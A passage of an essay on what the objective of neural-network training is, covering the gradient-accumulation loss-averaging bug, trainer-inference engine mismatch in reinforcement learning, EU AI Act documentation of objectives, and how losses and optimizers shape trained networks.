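A batch of text is often too large for a processor's memory. With gradient accumulation, the program works through the batch in pieces, adds up the gradients, and changes the weights once at the end. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) states the underlying assumption that four pieces of 8 texts should train a model exactly as one batch of 32 does.

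The assumption fails when the pieces differ in length. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The average loss per token is 110/100, or 1.1. But the programs first averaged within each piece, which gives 2 and 1, and then averaged the results, which gives 1.5. Each token in the short piece therefore counted nine times as much as a token in the long one.

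The two averages can rank models differently. A second model might have an average loss of 1 on the short piece and 1.4 on the long one. Its average of averages would be 1.2, better than the first model's 1.5, but its loss per token would be 1.36, worse than the first model's 1.1.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by a company that makes training software, credits someone named Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with finding it again in October 2024. Unsloth's engineers then trained with batches of 16 texts, split into different numbers of pieces, and the reported loss was higher when they used more pieces. Adding the gradients in a more precise format made no difference, which counted against the popular theory that rounding was the cause. When the engineers stopped dividing by the number of tokens, the loss curves coincided however the batches were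 split, so that division had to be the cause.

Unsloth also gives a proof that the faulty figure is always higher, but the proof assumes that the pieces have equal total losses. If the short piece has a total loss of 10 and the long one 180, the faulty figure (the average of averages) is 1.5, which is lower than the loss per token of 1.9.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published the next day, states that the correct loss is the total over all the pieces divided by the total number of non-padding tokens. The company's widely used Transformers library had contained the fault "for some time", and its engineers shipped a correction within 24 hours. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of the later version 4.46.1 still found a much larger loss with accumulation than without. The current *Transformers documentation*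 describes counting only the tokens that the model has to predict, which excludes the first token of a text because nothing comes before it.

Under the implementation argument, if someone trained a model with this library between 2021 and 2024 and split each batch into pieces, the objective was the average of averages, even though nobody knew it. Oddly, two people with the same data, model and batch size would have had different objectives if only one had enough memory to process the whole batch at once. That person would have trained on the loss per token. The average of averages also didn't appear in any single line of code. The line that computed the loss was right for each piece, and the error came from how another part of the program combined the pieces.

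The intention view gives a less definite answer, because people disagreed about what they wanted. In the thread *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user objected that the program should add the gradients, not average them, and someone replied that averaging is the natural extension of a loss that is already an average. In the Hacker News discussion of Unsloth's post, also titled *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter called the old behaviour "a feature, not a bug" because it weighted every example equally, whereas the correction weights every token equally. Another replied that this isn't really a matter of choice, because the corrected version maximises the probability of the data.

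The first commenter's description is right only if each piece holds a single text. With eight texts in a piece, the old code still weighted pieces equally, but a text's weight depended on which others shared its piece. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting that, though someone might sensibly want texts to count equally. The engineers' own standard was that accumulation should match the full batch, and the old code failed it whichever average one prefers. Full-batch training used the loss per token, so by that standard accumulation should use it too.

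Raymond Turner's test supports this. When the engineers at Hugging Face learned that the code and the definition differed, they kept the definition and changed the code. If they would have done the same in 2022, the loss per token was already the specification, and nobody noticed that the runs of those years didn't meet it. Theories based on selection favor the faulty average, because an engineer who compared runs by the printed loss was selecting on it. In the example, that engineer would have kept the second model. I think the specification is the better guide to what these engineers were trying to do, but even people who look to design history could give at least two answers about what the objective was during those years.

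The updates would not have shown which loss was the objective either. If the average gradients of the two pieces have the same length and an angle θ between them, the inner product of the faulty gradient and the correct one is proportional to 1 + cos θ, which is positive unless the two pieces' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. By the theorem of Shoji and colleagues, the faulty step is then also steepest descent on the correct loss, under some metric. This helps explain why the fault lasted so long, since the loss people wanted to lower usually went down. The fault did change the trained weights. In Unsloth's test with a small set of added weights, their distance from the full-batch result grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces rose, and rounding accounted for only 0.0068.

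### Two programs with the same weights

Both faults were in code that somebody could correct. Training can also depart from its apparent objective when neither program involved contains a mistake.

Reinforcement learning for a language model usually needs two programs, a fast inference engine that writes the replies and a trainer that computes the gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two often give the same token different probabilities, even though they load the same weights and should agree. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Yao and colleagues wrote out the textbook REINFORCE update, in which one model both picks the tokens and supplies the gradient, and compared it with the update these systems actually perform, in which the inference engine picks the tokens and the trainer supplies the gradient.

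Much of the difference comes from rounding, since the two programs add the same numbers in different orders. The inference engine may also be using weights from several updates ago. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows the effect in a sentence where the inference engine generated "The problem states that", but the trainer's most likely continuation at that point was a colon and a line break.

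Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why small differences can do so much harm. Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, and the reward is 1 whichever one the model writes. There is nothing to learn. If the trainer gives each token a probability of 0.5, writing A changes the logits in the direction (0.5, −0.5) and writing B changes them by the opposite amount, so on average nothing happens. But if the inference engine writes A 60% of the time, the average change is

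0.6 × (0.5, −0.5) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 0.5) = (0.1, −0.1)

and the program makes A more likely for no reason. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. It pulls the trainer towards the inference engine, which then receives the trainer's new weights, rounds them in the same biased way, and stays ahead. With ordinary rewards the pull reverses after a mistake, at points where the expected reward is below average.

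The zero-mismatch paper tested how much this matters by building an inference engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. With a standard engine, a 30-billion-weight model's score on competition mathematics fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 of training. With the exact engine, it kept rising and reached 0.534. In the first ten steps of another test, 17.3% of the probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their rewards with the standard engine, and none did with the exact engine. Some mismatches are less damaging. When Marek and Ryabinin rounded the inference engine's numbers only mildly, uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected versions.

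The first remedy, from Yao and colleagues, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's. In the example, the ratios are 0.5/0.6 for A and 0.5/0.4 for B, and the drift cancels exactly. Rare tokens can have very large ratios, so programs cap the ratios, and some of the drift returns. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the conference version of the report, finds that the capped method stabilises training even when the engine rounds aggressively. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average change, (0.1, −0.1), from every update.

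Neither remedy always works. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles for *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The model solved the puzzles 46.5% of the time when the two programs matched. With a heavily rounded engine, the success rate was 26.4% without correction, and subtracting the average restored it to 46.5%. With an engine that kept its original weights throughout, subtracting the average gave 12.2%, and combining it with the ratios gave 32%.

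The three views give different answers here than they did for the sign error. The trainer's code contains the usual loss for REINFORCE or GRPO, correctly written. Seeing the problem requires reading both the trainer and the engine and knowing how their arithmetic differs. Together, the two programs may not follow the gradient of any function, because the engine's probabilities also change with the weights and nothing guarantees that the average update passes the Jacobian test. The corrections are a further problem for the implementation argument. Marek and Ryabinin write theirs as an extra term in the coded loss, so by that argument it gives training a new objective, even though engineers add it to keep the old one.

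The intention view is also difficult to apply, because the intended goal is ambiguous. Li and Liu (2025), who call the problem "A Mismatch in Our Goals", state the goal as maximising the model's expected reward, but the trainer and the engine now give different expected rewards. If A earns 1 and B earns nothing, the model in the example earns 0.5 on average by the trainer's probabilities and 0.6 by the engine's. The weights that are best for one need not be best for the other (*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, 2025). Engineers used one symbol for both because they assumed that the two programs were the same model, so they didn't intend one rather than the other.

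Most people would presumably choose the engine's version, because an inference engine serves the finished model to users. But the ratio correction targets the trainer's version. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* therefore recommends removing the mismatch at its source by using a number format that rounds more finely. According to Marek and Ryabinin, this greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

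The update view works best in this case. Yao and colleagues diagnosed the fault by comparing two updates, and the loss itself was not faulty. But they could call the second update a departure only because they had derived the first from the goal of increasing expected reward.

### What developers have to write down

These distinctions matter in practice because the EU AI Act (2024) requires some developers to state in their technical documentation what their systems are "designed to optimise for". Annex IV sets this requirement for high-risk systems, and Annex XI sets it for general-purpose models, which include most large language models.

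Suppose a developer released the model from the night of the sign error. If the phrase refers to what the designers intended, the correct entry is "positive sentiment in fluent English", and a regulator who relied on it would expect the wrong behavior from the model. The phrase could also refer to the design as built, in which case the correct entry is the reversed reward. A developer who hadn't noticed the bug would then have filed a false statement in good faith.

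The first reading fits the text better, though the annexes don't settle which is right. The phrase appears among the specifications, next to the reasons for the main design choices. Annex IV separately requires the system's intended purpose, and Annex XI the tasks the model is meant to perform, so "designed to optimise for" should mean something narrower than what the developer hopes the product will do. Turner's notion of a specification is about right here, and under it the correct entry for a model trained in 2023 with the faulty average would be the loss per token.

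The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system (2025) do not settle which goal was the objective in the sign error. They describe explicit objectives as clearly stated goals that the developer encodes directly in the system, such as in a cost function or a cumulative reward. The team stated one goal and encoded another, so neither goal was both stated and encoded. The guidelines describe implicit objectives as unstated goals that one can infer from the system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions. This doesn't resolve the case either, because one could infer the reversed reward from the behaviour and the intended one from the assumptions.

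The OECD's explanatory memorandum on its own definition (2024) gives more weight to the code. It calls an objective explicit if the developer encodes it directly, for example through an objective function, and includes reinforcement learning systems among its examples. That favours treating the reversed reward as the objective, although the memorandum doesn't discuss mistakes. It treats the objectives of some other systems, such as language models that learn to produce plausible text, as implicit in their training data. Both ways of averaging a loss fit that description, so at that level of detail they are the same objective.

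Both documents aim to define what counts as an AI system, and a system qualifies whether its objectives are explicit or implicit, so the definition doesn't depend on classifying a bug correctly. The classification does matter for the annexes, because somebody has to fill in the entry and the Act requires developers to keep the documentation up to date.

After a fault, a developer should leave the description of the designed objective unchanged and add what the program did instead. For the averaging error, the addition might read: "During training, the program averaged the loss within groups of eight texts and then averaged the groups, so tokens in shorter groups counted for more." The developer should also name the affected models and state whether anyone has retrained them. The designed objective tells readers what the developer was aiming at, but they need the addition to predict the model's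 behaviour. If the developer knew of the fault and gave only the designed objective, the entry would mislead readers even though it described the design accurately.

When the mismatch is between the inference engine and the trainer, there may be no second function to report. The developer can instead name the two programs and their number formats, say how often the inference engine received new weights, and describe any correction. The settings for sampling tokens can also cause a mismatch. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of ROLL, a training framework that samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, while an unadjusted trainer computes its gradients as if any token could have been sampled. The paper surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed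 how they sampled tokens during training, seven had an uncorrected mismatch of this kind, which a statement of the loss alone would not have revealed.

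## What the coded loss explains about the trained network

Developers who document a loss hope to tell readers something about the network that training will produce. If the coded loss predicts what trained networks are like better than other candidate objectives do, that is a reason to call it the objective of training, regardless of the arguments from code and from design. But knowing the objective of training doesn't tell us what the trained network aims at, if anything, just as knowing that a school exists to produce good citizens doesn't tell us what a particular pupil wants.

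### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories each train a small model to estimate house prices, in thousands of pounds. The model has two weights, which are its estimates for a house in town and a house in the country. The training data contain one of each, at prices of 500 and 300. Call the errors in the two estimates x and y. Laboratory A cares more about town houses, so it runs program A, with the loss ½(4x² + y²). Laboratory B runs program B, with the loss ½(x² + y²). Both programs use gradient descent with the same learning rate, except that program B's is four times as large for the town weight. This makes up for the missing factor of 4 in program B's loss, so both programs change the weights by the same amount at each step. If the laboratories start from the same weights, they have the same weights at every later step.

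The finished models can't differ, so the choice of loss explains no difference between them. If a customer asks why the model values a town house at 500, we can answer well by citing either loss. If a network's aims depend only on its weights, both laboratories' models have the same aims, even if the training programs had different aims. Butlin's theory, which appeals to history instead, also implies that the models have the same aims.

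Both laboratories then add a third house, on the edge of town, which sold for 300. The model prices it at the average of its town and country estimates. Each laboratory adds half the squared error on this house to its loss and trains again. The model cannot match all three sale prices, because the average of 500 and 300 is 400. Laboratory A's model settles at about 490 for the town and 262 for the country, while Laboratory B's settles at 467 and 267. Town errors count more in A's loss, so A's model mostly lowers its country estimate. B's model lowers both estimates by the same amount.

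A larger model can also train differently in the two laboratories. Suppose the model in the two-house example has an added weight that both estimates share, and raising it by 1 raises each estimate by 1. If the town estimate is 100 too high and the country estimate is 200 too low, the derivative for the shared weight is 4 × 100 − 200 = 200 in Laboratory A and 100 − 200 = −100 in Laboratory B. A therefore lowers the weight and B raises it, whatever learning rate B chooses for it.

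Some changes of optimizer make the two laboratories' runs differ, and others don't. If Laboratory B adopts A's single learning rate of 0.1, errors of 100 and 100 become 60 and 90 in A but 90 and 90 in B. If both laboratories switch to Adam on the original two-weight problem, their runs still match, because Adam cancels the factor of 4.

Anyone who knew each laboratory's loss and optimizer could have predicted all this. A theorist who described Laboratory A using B's loss and a compensating metric, and kept that metric after the third house was added, would have wrongly predicted 467 and 267 for A. As an advocate of the update view can point out, the complete update rule takes the data as an input and so already covers the third house. But A's rule covers it by differentiating A's loss, and the shared weight requires a new rule, which the program obtains from the same loss. The coded loss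 is therefore useful for predicting what happens when somebody changes the rest of the program, as laboratories constantly do.

### Predicting language models from their training task

The house-price models are small enough to solve by hand. For language models, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to reason from the training task to the trained network. Its method comes from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, so one would expect these birds to have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which rely less on stored seeds. Experiments confirm this. McCoy and colleagues likewise ask what problem a language model had to solve during training. They describe that problem in terms of the task of predicting the next word, the Internet text that supplied the examples, and the neural network that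 had to do the predicting.

They infer that a language model should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter, such as decoding a shift cipher. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. Only one answer is correct, however strange the message. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will assign probability to several answers, partly according to how common each is in English. Suppose a wrong decoding is 100 times as common as the right one. If what the model has learned about the cipher favours the right one by only 20 to 1, the model will favour the wrong one by 5 to 1.

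To test this, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable version of each by replacing some of its words, and a very improbable version by shuffling the result. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly and 13% of the improbable ones. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. The models could spell almost all of 1,000 test words, so the failures didn't happen because the models couldn't identify individual letters.

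The frequency of the task also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, because internet users often hide spoilers with it, but it is no easier to decode by rule. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words of this answer have the right lengths and the fourth is correct, but the rest is a fluent guess.

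These results are from models that OpenAI has long since replaced. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that language models would do worse on some versions of the tasks than on others, not that they couldn't do them. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, which OpenAI had explicitly trained to reason. o1 did substantially better on many of the tests but showed the same qualitative patterns.

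### How much of the prediction comes from the loss

The cipher results show that facts about training can predict surprising failures. It's less clear that the coded loss contributes much to these predictions, because the two shifts differ in how often they appear in the data, and a network would probably do better on the more common one under almost any sensible loss.

Sensitivity to probable answers depends more on the task than on the exact formula in the code. Suppose a phrase in the training text continues with the same word 70% of the time, and the model gives that word probability q. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when q is 0.7. The average squared error between predicted and target probabilities is also lowest there, so training on it would encourage a model to learn the same statistics. The average absolute error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is lowest when q is 1. A model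 trained on that loss should become overconfident, but it would still favour common text. The cipher experiment therefore supports the view that next-word prediction shaped GPT-4, but it doesn't favour cross-entropy over these alternatives as the loss used.

The models had also had more than one kind of training. McCoy and colleagues note that developers follow next-word prediction with a phase that adjusts the model to human preferences, which they leave out of their analysis because it is much shorter. If the most recent loss determined how a network behaves, o1 should have lost the old patterns, but it kept them. However, the follow-up paper also says that o1's training probably still included next-word prediction, and OpenAI changed other things besides the loss. A cleaner test would be to train two networks on the same text with the same optimizer but different losses, then give both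 the ciphers.

The results also don't show that GPT-4 *aims* at probable text. McCoy and colleagues recommend viewing a model that solves maths problems as a next-word predictor that somebody is using to solve them. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against that kind of inference. A child may partly learn addition because only correct addition predicts the next word when a teacher says "three plus three is". But an adult who adds two numbers is carrying the one, not predicting what a teacher will say. Similarly, someone trying only to read what a badly smudged letter says will fill the gaps with likely words, and will sometimes produce a fluent mistake. GPT-4's answer about the apocalypse is what one would expect from a system that was trying to decode the message and had learned English better than the cipher.

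### A predictive defence of the loss

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner writes that loss functions "chisel circuits" into networks, and he would rather reason about those circuits than about goals that a loss represents. When he distinguished the physical loss from the mathematical one, a commenter replied that reasoning from the loss works. The commenter argued that gradient descent, given enough time, tends to correct behaviour that gets a high loss, so such behaviour is a worry mainly where optimization is difficult or where a single failure could be catastrophic before training corrects it. A network selected for low loss in many situations will also, other things being equal, get a low loss in new ones. The commenter added that if Turner's approach is better, it ought to help people predict existing systems, such as language models.

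Turner agreed, but asked what his approach was supposed to be superior to, and whether it was the claim that GPT-3 reliably minimises prediction error. The commenter replied with a more specific method. One first assumes that GPT-3 has certain knowledge and reasoning abilities. For any new input, one then works out the best prediction of the next token if the input came from the training distribution, given only that knowledge and those abilities. The commenter thought that many people already predict GPT-3's behaviour this way, that it generally works well, and that many of GPT-3's apparent errors disappear when one thinks harder about the training data.

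The method explains the cipher results well. In ordinary text, a request to decode a message is usually followed by a sensible sentence. A predictor that is good at English but bad at decoding a shift of 12 should therefore write a sensible sentence that fits whatever it can decode, as GPT-4 did. The method also suggests that GPT-3 would write "Boris" in the 2024 article about the prime minister, because it implies only that the network's predictions would have earned a low loss on text like the training data, not that they earn a low loss on every text.

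The weak point of this method is its first step, estimating which abilities the network will acquire. The loss doesn't show this, and the commenter conceded that it depends on many uncertain facts about what language models can learn. Anyone who sees GPT-4 fail can explain the failure afterwards by assuming the model had less ability, so a real prediction requires estimating its abilities beforehand from other evidence. In reinforcement learning, the gap between maximising reward and what agents learn to do can be large. A participant in a related discussion pointed out that trained agents often fail to maximise reward even in situations they met during training, because they never learn the most expert tricks. Turner's emphasis on which circuits the updates strengthen seems better suited to explaining what an agent failed to learn. But it is hard to see how anyone could trace billions of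 weight changes well enough to predict a language model's next words as well as they could by asking what usually follows in the text.

The commenter's method doesn't assume that GPT-3 wants to predict anything, so we couldn't infer from its success what the network aims at. The method also doesn't settle whether the training objective covers new text. *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* notes that if the objective doesn't cover new text, an inner alignment failure, in which the trained network pursues something other than its training objective, is impossible by definition. People who worry about such failures therefore have to say how they extend the objective to new text, but someone who only wants to predict GPT-3 can use whichever extension predicts it best.

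### One measure for many optimizers

The coded loss is also used, more routinely, to measure progress. Researchers comparing optimizers, as in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), need a measure that means the same thing under different update rules. If one optimizer brings a model to a loss of 3.0 in 10,000 steps and another does so in 8,000, the second is 1.25 times as fast. Comparing weights or updates would not work, because two optimizers can produce very different weights in equally good models.

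Scaling laws use the loss in much the same way. These are formulas that researchers fit to small training runs in order to forecast large ones. A common form is

E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other five numbers from the small runs. The formula gives the expected loss of a model before anyone has paid to train it. Here, though, the loss is what the formula predicts. The work of explanation falls to the size of the model and the amount of data, and the fitted numbers can change if the laboratory trains with a different optimizer.

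To compare models by their loss, laboratories also have to use the same loss. In the example of the two laboratories, the same model with errors of 100 and 0 has a loss of 20,000 in Laboratory A and 5,000 in Laboratory B. The laboratories would have to agree on one loss, and they couldn't choose it just by looking at their code, because each had coded its own. Similarly, researchers who compare language models usually report the cross-entropy on held-out text and leave out any terms for balancing experts or penalising large weights, so the measure they share is only part of what some of their programs differentiate. A conventionalist can fairly say that they agreed on this measure because it is useful. But it is useful partly because so many programs contain it as a replaceable component, which lets an engineer change the optimizer without changing the measure.

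### Equal losses and different networks

Even when loss is a good measure of progress, networks with the same loss can differ in ways it doesn't measure. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) describes three such differences in language models. Models that trained for longer did better on later tasks, even after their pretraining loss had stopped improving. Among models with the same loss, those from standard training algorithms did better than adversarially trained ones, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

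The comparison of model sizes is weak evidence about the update rule, because the architecture changed. The other two comparisons are more relevant. In the one with longer training, even the program was the same, and only the number of updates differed. The paper concludes that standard training has an *implicit bias*, meaning a tendency to end up at some settings of the weights rather than others with equally low loss.

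The paper found the effect especially when the loss was nearly as low as possible, where an average can't hide large differences in what models are good at. At higher losses, it can. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 on both news and mathematics, while another has 2.5 on news and 1.5 on mathematics. If the two kinds of text are equally common, both models average 2.0, but the second should be the better one to adapt for mathematics. Calculating the coded loss separately for each kind of text would then explain the difference. But a model with nearly the lowest possible cross-entropy must make predictions close to the true probabilities on almost all of the text, so two such models can't have traded news for mathematics to any great extent. They must make similar predictions on the training text but arrive at them differently, and that difference affects how well they adapt to another task.

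A model with two weights shows how an optimizer can create such a difference. The model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs of 2 and 1 and a correct output of 2, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 give a loss of zero. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves along the direction (2, 1) and settles at (0.8, 0.4). Sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages, moves both weights by the same amount and, if its steps shrink suitably, settles at about (0.67, 0.67). Given new inputs of 1 and 3, the first model outputs 2.0 and the second about 2.67. The coded loss was the same for both models and fell to zero in both cases. It explains why the final weights satisfy the equation, but the optimizer determined which of the possible weights training found. In the case of the two laboratories, by contrast, different losses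 led to the same network.

### Choosing an optimizer for the network it finds

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that an optimizer can affect which network training finds, as well as how fast, because a neural network's loss has many low points. They want researchers to choose optimizers partly for the kind of network each one finds. The view that an optimizer only affects the speed of training comes from problems with a single lowest point, like pricing the town and country houses.

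A network that learns one task and then another often forgets the first, because the new updates overwrite weights that the old task needed. Pascanu and colleagues compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits under three different scramblings of the pixels, one after another. They tuned each optimizer separately and started all three from the same initial weights in each trial. They stopped training on each task according to the test error, so that the results would reflect forgetting more than speed. Averaged over the three tasks and ten random seeds, the networks trained with Shampoo did best.

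Another test trained the network on only the digits 0 and 1, then only 2 and 3, and so on through the pairs. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't remove the difference.

Pascanu and colleagues suggest a mechanism. SGD and Adam adjust each weight without accounting for how a change in one weight alters the gradient for another. If several weights could correct the same error, these optimizers move all of them, overshoot, and have to move back. Shampoo accounts for some of these interactions, so it should disturb less of the network. In the experiment with scrambled pixels, the Shampoo network did represent its inputs in fewer dimensions than the others, which leaves more room for later tasks. The evidence is thin, because the networks were small and the tasks artificial,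 and Pascanu and colleagues call their examples "more akin to thought experiments". Still, someone who knew only the coded loss and the data would have missed a practically important difference.

A defender of the coded loss can point out that forgetting involves a change of task. While the network learns 2 and 3, its loss doesn't include 0 and 1, so it doesn't penalize forgetting them. To prevent this, an engineer could add the old digits to the loss. Pascanu and colleagues accept a similar point about architecture, that redesigning the model can often have the same effect, but they think changing the optimizer is sometimes easier, especially when a developer starts from a large pretrained model.

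Their other example is an optimizer that produces sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero and an engineer can delete them with little harm. An earlier method, Powerpropagation, replaces each weight with a power of another number. With a power of 2, and ignoring signs, the weight is φ² and the program trains φ. When φ is near zero, a small change in φ changes φ² much less, so small weights tend to stay small. Pascanu and colleagues propose keeping the weights as they are and changing the optimizer, so that it multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. If that power is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, a weight of 1 moves by 0.1 and a weight of 0.01 moves by 0.001.

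Powerpropagation and the matching optimizer have been described as having identical dynamics, but this is exactly right only for very small steps. Suppose φ is 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight φ² is 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. In one step, Powerpropagation moves φ to 0.98, which makes the weight 0.9604, while the matching optimizer moves the weight directly to 0.96.

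In the optimizer version, the coded loss can be an ordinary measure of error with no term for sparsity. Pascanu and colleagues doubt that adding a penalty to it could produce exactly the same effect. An engineer who accepts slower training to get a sparse network is still trying to produce one, so by the design-history argument sparsity is part of what training aims at. The finished network has few large weights, but that is no reason to think the network itself aims at having few.
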